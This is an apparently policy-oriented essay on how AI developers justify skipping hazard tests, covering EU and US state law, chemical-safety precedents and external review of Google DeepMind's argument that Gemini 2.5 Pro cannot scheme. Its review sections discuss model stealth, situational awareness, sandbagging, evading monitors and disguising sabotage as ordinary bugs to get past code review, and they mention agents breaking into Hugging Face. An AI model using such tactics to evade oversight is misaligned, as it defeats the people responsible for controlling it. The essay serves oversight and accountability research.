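In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but said it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This was a burden of proof in the full sense, because the rule determined what would happen if the evidence was inconclusive.

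The new measures included tighter security for the model's weights and classifiers to detect dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic designed the classifiers to be narrow so that they would rarely affect ordinary users. It also said it had ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards for Opus 4, and the need for the new measures for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It was therefore still relying on inability arguments for the hazards where it thought they worked.

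OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It classified the system as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards for that level, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI made a similar decision about cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

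These cases show that a company can accept the burden of proof and still release a product. They are weaker evidence that companies would accept it if doing so seriously disrupted their plans. Both companies had already been preparing the safeguards and could switch them on without a long delay to a release. OpenAI's pause in work on Astra in August 2026 was more disruptive, but it covered only internal activities that didn't yet meet the new controls. No company has shown what it would do if it couldn't rule out a danger and had no adequate safeguards, when the commercial pressure to interpret the evidence favorably would be much greater.

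The companies' current frameworks assign the burden of proof less clearly than Anthropic's old rule did. OpenAI's framework lets its safety committee ask for deeper study when results are inconclusive, but does not specify which safeguards should apply in the meantime. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, which puts the burden on them but sets no precise standard. At Google DeepMind, someone has to justify retesting a later version of a model, whereas METR's template requires the developer to justify skipping the full tests.

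### Arguing out of the EU's rules

Laws vary in how they treat a developer that wants to leave something out.

| Rule | Who has to justify an exclusion | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | The developer, to the European Commission | The model keeps its systemic-risk classification |
| EU Code of Practice | A developer that signs, in a report to the AI Office | The developer applies its own criteria, with a safety margin |
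| California and New York | Nobody, unless the developer's own framework requires it | The exclusion stands unless the state proves a violation |
| Illinois, from 2028 | As in California, but an auditor reports on compliance | The exclusion stands if the framework allows it |

Article 52 of the AI Act comes closest to a formal burden of proof. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. The Commission must reject arguments that fall short, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The developer must then meet all the duties that apply to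 systemic-risk models, including evaluations, incident reports and adequate cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it intends to apply this. The developer has the burden of producing evidence, and its arguments must be "manifestly calling into question this presumption". Evidence that merely raised a doubt would presumably not be enough. The developer should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. The further the training compute exceeds the threshold, the harder the exception will be to win.

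Several of the Commission's rules address ways in which exclusions go wrong elsewhere.

- A developer can't argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it has safeguards. Safeguards count as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.
- Submitting an argument doesn't suspend the developer's duties, so it gains nothing by submitting a weak one to buy time.
- If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially, or when it turns out that the original information was misleading or substantially incomplete. The Commission may then reverse its decision.

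Developers also have protections. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, let it respond, and give it access to the file. The Commission must also give reasons for its decision. If the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it needs new and detailed reasons. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

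Article 52 covers the classification of a whole model, so a developer can't use it to exclude biology while keeping cybersecurity. The classification also depends on other models, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects that level to rise over time, so a model could avoid the classification because its rivals had improved, even though it was as dangerous as before. The Commission can still designate such a model under separate criteria.

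For single hazards, the Code of Practice matters more. Signatories must justify in detail in their reports why they consider each systemic risk acceptable, and their safety margins must allow for weak elicitation. CSET points out that developers choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They must set the criteria in advance, however, which makes it harder to relax them just before a release. The Code is voluntary, and Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign, though it still has to comply with the Act.

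A model can also fall outside the rules because it is too narrow. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only plays chess or predicts the weather is out of scope even at ten times that amount. These exclusions are sensible, because a weather model clearly won't help with a cyberattack. Although a narrow model lacks most dangerous abilities, it may still have some. For example, the same reasoning could exclude a specialized model trained on genomes, which might be very useful for designing a pathogen.

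### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A developer could argue that this covers all its internal testing, including tests of a model's hacking skills. The wording fits that reading fairly well. There is also a sensible reason for it, since a law that required a full risk assessment before each experiment on an unfinished model would stop much useful work, including safety research.

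The European Commission's guidelines support a narrower reading. The Commission considers a model's life to start with its large pre-training run, and counts later versions by the same developer as the same model. It expects developers to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously throughout that life. Developers may also have to notify the Commission before training is complete, which would make little sense if their duties began only when the model went on sale.

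The two readings are easiest to reconcile for a model that the developer eventually sells, since the developer's duties can then date from the start of training. A model that never goes on the market is harder to bring under the Act. That is a serious gap, because the Hugging Face break-in came mainly from an internal research model during a test, before any sale. The exemption makes sense for work that stays in the laboratory, but not for a test that can reach other people's computers. Only the courts can decide whether the present wording allows that distinction.

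SB 53 deals with internal models more directly. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. A large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months, but it doesn't have to convince the office that the risks are low.

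### The American state laws

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, but leaves the thresholds and tests to the developer. When the developer releases a new model, it must summarize the assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to list the assessments it didn't carry out or justify omitting them, although if it redacts part of a published document, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

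The law holds a developer to its own promises, so a vaguer framework gives the state less to enforce. A developer that materially changes its framework, including by weakening it, must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may avoid this requirement if it can present the change as a clarification.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose Heron's developer writes that the model "does not reach our threshold for biological weapons" without having run any biology tests. California's attorney general could argue that readers would take this as a report of test results. The developer could reply that its statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", which the law accepts as an exception. A written justification from before the release would help the developer show that the statement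 was reasonable as well as sincere, so the rule gives careful companies some reason to keep one. But the rule is hard to apply to a developer that doesn't mention a hazard at all.

Legislators added the exception in a later version of the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Protecting honest mistakes is reasonable because experts in the field often disagree about what a test means. The smaller penalty is harder to defend for companies whose models cost far more than that to train.

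The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the risk from information a model gives if the public could already find much the same information elsewhere, as long as that other source isn't itself a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind these laws cover). A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot. OpenAI's argument that other open-weight models already scored close to gpt-oss in biology would not qualify. This restriction prevents a series of developers from each using the previous one's release as an excuse.

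Enforcement is the weakest part of SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group advocates stronger federal rules, but the text of the law supports its complaint. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and would ordinarily have to prove the violation with evidence held mostly by the developer. The law therefore puts the burden of proof on the side with less information, and its whistleblower protections only partly correct the imbalance.

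New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies most of this, including the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the framework has to describe the developer's methods "in detail", and fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The most important difference for exclusions may be that the law creates an office that can make rules and consider additional requirements for reporting or publication. The office could perhaps use that power to make developers list the tests they skipped and explain why, though the law doesn't require it to.

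From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's requirements for frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor needs expertise in the safety of frontier models and can't have a financial interest in the developer or accept payment that depends on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor's report must address whether the developer substantially complied and where it materially deviated. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

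An auditor could discover that a developer had skipped a test its framework required, or had applied an unwritten exception. California would then depend much less on leaks. But the audit checks compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. If that framework lets the developer skip tests for any model the developer considers weaker, an auditor can confirm compliance without asking whether the model was dangerous.

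Legislators may have had little choice but to pass modest laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The states have improved on voluntary promises by turning them into enforceable duties, but they have not required a developer to show that it was right to exclude a hazard or test.

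### Two older models

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, has long required that kind of justification. A company that makes or imports a chemical above a certain quantity must register it and supply a standard set of safety information, with more required for larger quantities. If the company wants to leave out a test, it must state the reason in its registration. The law allows three general grounds: the test isn't scientifically necessary, it isn't technically possible, or people's exposure to the chemical is too low to require it.

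The grounds for skipping a test under REACH resemble those that AI developers use. A company can call a test unnecessary because a similar chemical has already been through it, much as a developer relies on a reference model. REACH allows this method, known as read-across, only if the borrowed results cover the key measurements of the missing test and are adequate for assessing the risk, and if the company documents the method. OpenAI's sentence about Luna would be unlikely to meet comparable conditions, because Luna was tested on different skills from those the skipped tests measure.

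Requiring companies to give reasons has not ensured that the reasons are good. The European Chemicals Agency, which checks a share of the registrations, has often rejected read-across arguments, commonly because a company had shown that two chemicals have similar structures but not that they have similar effects in the body. The agency could find these failures because companies had to write their reasons down and it had the expertise and authority to ask for the missing test. Omissions are also easy to see under REACH because it starts from an agreed list of standard tests, which AI regulators lack.

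ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standards for information security and AI management, each contain a reference list of controls, which are measures such as restricting access to data or assigning responsibility for a system. An organization that wants certification has to write a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it needs and justifies leaving out any on the reference list. It has to show that it considered each omitted control and give a reason that an auditor can examine, but it doesn't have to prove that the control would be useless.

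A developer could do the same for hazards. For Heron, the statement might look like this:

| Hazard | Decision | Reason | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Tested and ruled out | Scores far below the threshold on a version without refusals | Better elicitation methods, or access to new tools |
| Nuclear weapons | Not tested | No valid test outside a classified setting; the model refuses high-risk questions | A government agency that can run a test |
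| Automated AI research | Not tested | Scores well below an assessed model on closely related tasks | A new version, or a higher estimate of the assessed model's ability |
| Long-range autonomy | Not ruled out | No reliable test, so safeguards stay on | A test that experts accept |

A developer that had already thought its decisions through would need a few days to prepare a table like this, and others would need longer. The table would replace unexplained omissions with claims that people can dispute. The lists in the ISO standards wouldn't work as rows, because they cover how an organization manages its systems, not what a model might help someone do. The four risks in the EU Code would be a reasonable start. But the Code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their reports, and only in limited circumstances, so the public might never see the table even if a developer completed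 every row.

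## How outside reviewers challenge an exclusion

A written reason for an exclusion does little good until somebody outside the company tries to refute it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) challenges Google DeepMind's unusually explicit 2025 argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme, which means to pursue goals covertly against its developer's intentions. The reviewers object that several steps in the argument have little support. They ran no tests on the model and don't claim that it was dangerous.

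### Google DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the argument in May 2025. Its top-level claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in internal use at the company, even if it was misaligned. Two premises support it:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness.
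2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough of at least one of these abilities.

Stealth is a model's ability to do something harmful without its overseers noticing. A model has situational awareness if it knows facts about its own training, deployment and oversight, uses them to reach a goal, and looks for more. The bar for stealth is high because Phuong and colleagues compare the model with employees. They reason that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employer, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those people to succeed.

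The argument does not require knowing the model's goals. If a schemer needs both abilities, showing that the model lacks one of them is enough.

Google DeepMind gave the model 50 tries at each challenge. The model never succeeded on eight of the 11 situational-awareness challenges. Its best result on the other three was 42%, on a task that required changing its own configuration to access more tools. It did badly on three of the five stealth challenges. On the other two, it did about as well as people, succeeding about 44% of the time at sabotaging someone's decision and about 35% of the time at a task that involves getting around an overseer.

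These scores are low for a model that supposedly might scheme, and Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below its threshold. But a model that fails 50 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 6% per try. That may be reassuring for a single agent, but less so for one that thousands of employees run every day.

### What the review found

The review team's six members each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind. The company clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no reply from the company.

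The team used Assurance 2.0, a framework in which a safety argument is finished only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. They tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, a standard way for safety engineers to counter the bias of whoever wrote the argument. They also praised Google DeepMind for stating its argument clearly, publishing its tests and listing doubts of its own, which included ten of the 20 doubts, or "defeaters", in the review's main list.

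Many of the problems concern the argument's scope and undefined terms. The top-level claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the reasoning covers only harm through scheming. Phuong and colleagues don't define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind left the exact threshold to society. Before they could continue, the reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. "Basic" situational awareness has no definition either, so nobody can say whether the tests cover it.

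The term "model" is also unclear. Employees use a model together with instructions, tools, stored notes, monitors and people who approve its actions. The reviewers outlined a system of 11 such components and found that the tests covered only one, the language model. The others can supply what the model lacks. For example, a model need not work out how its overseers check its work if a document in its instructions tells it. "Internal deployment" is also ambiguous, since it might mean Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes software that billions of people use.

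Google DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this period to anything measurable. The reviewers point out that situational awareness, planning and understanding what other people believe all make a product more useful. The company was therefore working to give its models the abilities that its safety argument assumed they lacked. An exclusion of this kind needs an early expiry date and a list of results that would end it sooner.

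The reviewers' criticism that the argument lacks a record of hazards, numerical risk targets and much else is weaker than it looks. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had published it as research. Many of these omissions are normal in a research paper. But Google DeepMind cited the argument in the model's public documentation, so readers had some reason to treat it as part of the case for safety.

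The argument depends heavily on its first premise, that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. Suppose Google DeepMind was 80% sure that the model lacked enough stealth and, independently, 80% sure that it lacked enough situational awareness. If severe harm requires both abilities, the chance that the model could cause it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If either ability is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. The reviewers think either might be enough. A stealthy model without situational awareness could do harm if somebody gave it the relevant information, and a model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommend that Google DeepMind show the model lacks each ability.

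### Whether accidents refute a claim about sabotage

The stealth requirement rests on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind labels its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. They then looked for counterexamples.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, one change that the company had accepted was enough to cause the damage, without anyone hiding anything.

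The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents were accidents, while Google DeepMind's argument is about sabotage. Read literally, its premise is that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", and CrowdStrike is enough to show that this is false. (Knight Capital is not, because its loss was less than half of the $1 billion in the reviewers' own definition.) But Phuong and colleagues evidently meant people who do harm on purpose, and an accident can't refute that claim. Companies make huge numbers of changes and catch most of the bad ones, so the famous disasters are the few that got through. A saboteur would need a particular harmful change to get through, and might be caught at the first attempt.

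The accidents give some reason to doubt the intended version, because a saboteur can disguise a harmful change as a mistake. Suppose code review catches 99% of such changes. If the company investigates and removes anyone it catches, a saboteur has a 1% chance of success. If the company instead treats each one as an ordinary bug and asks for a correction, a saboteur who submits 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Coding agents constantly introduce ordinary bugs and write much more code than a person does. A model might therefore need considerably less stealth than the best human saboteur, though these cases don't show how much less.

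The reviewers mention a better example, the French bank Société Générale, only in an appendix. In 2008 the bank lost €4.9 billion after a trader hid unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. He acted deliberately and covertly, and the bank's controls had flagged his trades many times, which suggests that his stealth was not exceptional. But this is a single case from finance. A company could get more direct evidence by asking engineers of varying skill to slip harmless dummy faults past its code review and counting how many succeed.

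### Counter-cases

The reviewers built three counter-cases. A counter-case goes further than a defeater because it is a connected argument that the safety case as a whole does not justify its conclusion.

The reviewers count about three distinct situational-awareness tests rather than 11, because nine of the 11 challenges require the same insight, that the model can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. They think only two of the five stealth challenges tell us much, covering up traces of an action and evading an automated monitor. They consider the results on the two where the model matched people weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim. Google DeepMind also didn't apply any method for ruling out sandbagging. Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model couldn't reliably do these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked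 the corresponding abilities in real use.

The same counter-case includes a much stronger objection to testing. In industries such as aviation, engineers often have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is around one in a billion, and no known method can establish this by testing a system from the outside. By the usual statistical rule, it would take about three billion trials without a failure. This is a good reason to look for other evidence, such as a model's internal activity. But if AI exclusions had to meet the same standard, every inability argument would fail, including those for models that are plainly weak.

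The counter-case about human oversight is the most damaging of the three because the stealth requirement depends on that oversight. Google DeepMind doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can stop it, or who has the authority to do so. Models work faster than people, produce more than anyone can read, and run as many copies with the same faults. Staff may also check a model less carefully once they are used to it. Google DeepMind had acknowledged several of these problems but had not resolved them.

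The last counter-case is that testing a product isn't enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. The company needs to control changes between versions, protect its testing software from the model under test, and give someone the power to stop a release. The first requirement applies to Google DeepMind, which ran its stealth and situational-awareness tests on a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro but drew a conclusion covering versions up to June. That was consistent with its four-month period, but the company reported no results from these tests for the later versions. An outside group tested a May version for scheming and sabotage, using its own methods, and judged it not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm by scheming.

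### Dropping the inability branch

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to apply Google DeepMind's argument to an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Engineers in other industries often build a product's safety case partly from the safety cases of its components, so RobotCorp would naturally start with Google DeepMind's.

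Google DeepMind's argument fitted RobotCorp badly because it depends on oversight inside Google that a customer doesn't get with the model. RobotCorp would also consider any death, or a loss above $10 million, unacceptable, whereas the earlier review used $1 billion to define severe harm.

The team kept the inability argument as one branch of RobotCorp's safety case and added two more. One relies on physical limits that keep a robot safe whatever its software does. The other relies on checks that catch harmful code before it reaches the product. Of the 18 remaining defeaters (reasons the safety case might fail), 11 applied to the inability branch. The team sees "a strong case for removing the inability related branch" and expects to leave it out of any future version.

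Barrett and colleagues also think that Google DeepMind misclassified its argument. An inability argument should hold wherever the model is used. Google DeepMind's conclusion holds only while people oversee the model, so it is an argument about control. If a manager cuts the number of code reviewers, an exclusion based on this argument could fail even though the model has not changed.

Barrett and Bloomfield led both the April review and the August paper, so the paper does not independently confirm the review. RobotCorp is also fictional, and most of the evidence for its new controls is marked as still to be gathered. The team had to change the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund development of the controls. The exercise shows that this inability argument would be of little use to a customer, but it does not show that the alternatives would work. Barrett and colleagues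 would welcome an inability argument that assumed no oversight, because any customer could rely on it. However, they doubt that anyone can still make one for the most capable models, and cite the Hugging Face break-in.

### A procedure, with an example

Few outsiders can devote four person-months to one exclusion, but the reviewers noticed many of the main problems when they first read the paper. A shorter challenge can keep the parts of their work that were most productive. Suppose the developer of the imaginary model Heron writes: "Heron cannot help a novice break into a company's network, because this requires writing exploits, and Heron cannot write them." As evidence, the developer reports that Heron wrote a working exploit for only one of 40 known software flaws.

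1. Restate the exclusion precisely enough that it could turn out to be false, with the model version, the conditions and an expiry date. After some discussion, the developer agrees to this: "With five tries and ordinary tools, Heron 1.2 can get a novice into fewer than one in ten small-company networks. This holds until March 1." The developer had never put a number on the claim before.
2. Identify the ground. Heron's developer is making an inability argument, so the reviewers need evidence about the model, not about the wording of a rule.
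3. Look for a route to the harm that avoids the supposedly necessary ability. Intruders can often log in with a stolen or easily guessed password and never need an exploit. OpenAI's agents used leaked credentials, along with software flaws, to get into Hugging Face.
4. Inspect the elicitation record. The developer had given Heron one try at each flaw and a budget of 2 million tokens, and Heron had refused to attempt 12 of the 40. The low score is weak evidence even about exploits.
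5. Agree on the result that would reverse the exclusion before anyone runs a test. The reviewers propose 30 practice networks with weak passwords and typical defences. If Heron gets into none of them, its true rate is below 10% with 95% confidence, and the exclusion stands. If it gets into seven or more, the rate is above 10% with the same confidence, and the exclusion is wrong. Anything in between leaves the question open.
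6. Run the test. The reviewers use a version of Heron that doesn't refuse and give it five tries at each network, with 50 million tokens per try. At about $10 a run, the 150 runs cost $1,500. Heron gets into four networks.
7. Publish the result, including any disagreement. The developer objects that the practice networks had no second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. The reviewers reply that many small companies don't have one either.

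Four successes don't show that Heron is over the threshold, but they are too many to rule it out. The developer therefore has to move break-ins from "ruled out" to "not ruled out" and apply whatever safeguards it uses in that case. It can keep a narrower exclusion for writing exploits if a better test supports it. Many challenges will probably end with the developer keeping a smaller claim than it started with.

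The third step takes the fewest resources, and here it weakened the exclusion the most. It required no access to the model, only someone who knew how intruders work. It can also mislead, because a clever person can think of a route to almost any harm. The later steps test whether a model can actually take that route.

The procedure needs protection against biased reviewers as well as biased developers. A reviewer who wants to embarrass the company could choose 30 networks that are very easy to break into, so both sides should agree on the networks and the pass mark. For biological weapons, reviewers cannot run a small independent test of the real task, so they have to use a proxy test or stop after examining the developer's own evidence.

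### What developers publish

An outsider can do the first three steps with public documents, but can inspect the elicitation record only if the developer publishes one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) presents a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the danger a test is relevant to, how testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's scores, human scores for comparison, and how the developer interpreted the results. The standard measures how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

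Publishing some of these details could help an attacker, so STREAM lets a developer withhold them if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. This is a sensible answer to the usual objection that developers can't explain their exclusions without revealing dangerous information.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, among the most detailed available at the time. For any single test, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria, even in part. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most five of 19. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and eight of 22 for another. Developers could improve a good deal by copying each other, since at least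 one report met each of 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. These include the two that a reviewer of an exclusion needs most: full details of elicitation and a specific result that would have overturned the developer's conclusion. OpenAI has since published numerical marks for some of its biology tests, so these scores shouldn't be read as a description of current practice.

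Missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that excluded o3 from further tests because it tied with o1 would have been relying on a version too easy to show the difference between them. Reed and colleagues also supplied the human experts' scores missing from Google DeepMind's report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and about level on the others, though for one test the experts had taken a harder version.

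### Access to the evidence

METR has drawn on unpublished material as well as public documents. Since October 2025, it has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had given METR five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR published both its original and updated reviews, and expected Anthropic to change the public report in response. Readers can therefore see how the criticism affected the argument. The April review of Google DeepMind's case involved no such exchange, and the reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing information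 that the company may already have had.

Reviewers with access to a developer's systems can also find problems that no document mentions. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its agents and keeping them secure, and found several new vulnerabilities. An argument that relies on monitoring is weaker if the monitoring can be evaded, so this kind of test bears directly on it.

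For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies had to approve any non-public information in the report. METR states that the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

In November, by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of its research speed. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see that part of the argument is secret, but they can't check that part. If METR agrees with an exclusion for reasons it can't publish, readers have to rely on METR's judgment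 rather than on evidence. That is still better than relying on the company's judgment, because METR has less to gain from a release.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason. Outside testers had usually received only the finished model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research would benefit from more work of this kind, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

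Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators who can publish their conclusions. It requires them to have expertise in testing and to hold no shares in the company they assess. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

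| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR has | More limited rights |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Separate projects, each with an agreed scope | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

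Press reports match this account of METR's terms at Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses the lack of a veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stresses the power to redact. Both matter because a company that can't block a report may still be able to remove the details readers need to judge it, as the November assessment showed.

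According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. OpenAI has agreed that they can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. This review resembles the review of an exclusion because it examines the tests as well as the model.

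OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access, and critics think the company has not delivered it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of evaluators. He accepts that the pilot may satisfy a separate pledge OpenAI made under a White House accord, and hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller access Altman described.

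For exclusions, the agreed scope of a review may matter more than the depth of access. OpenAI describes its embedded assessments as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Under that description, an assessor could spend months on site without examining the decision to skip GPT-6 Luna's Critical-level biology tests. To prevent this, an evaluator could ask for its agreement to include a list of the tests and safeguards the company has decided not to apply, and the right to choose which of them to examine.
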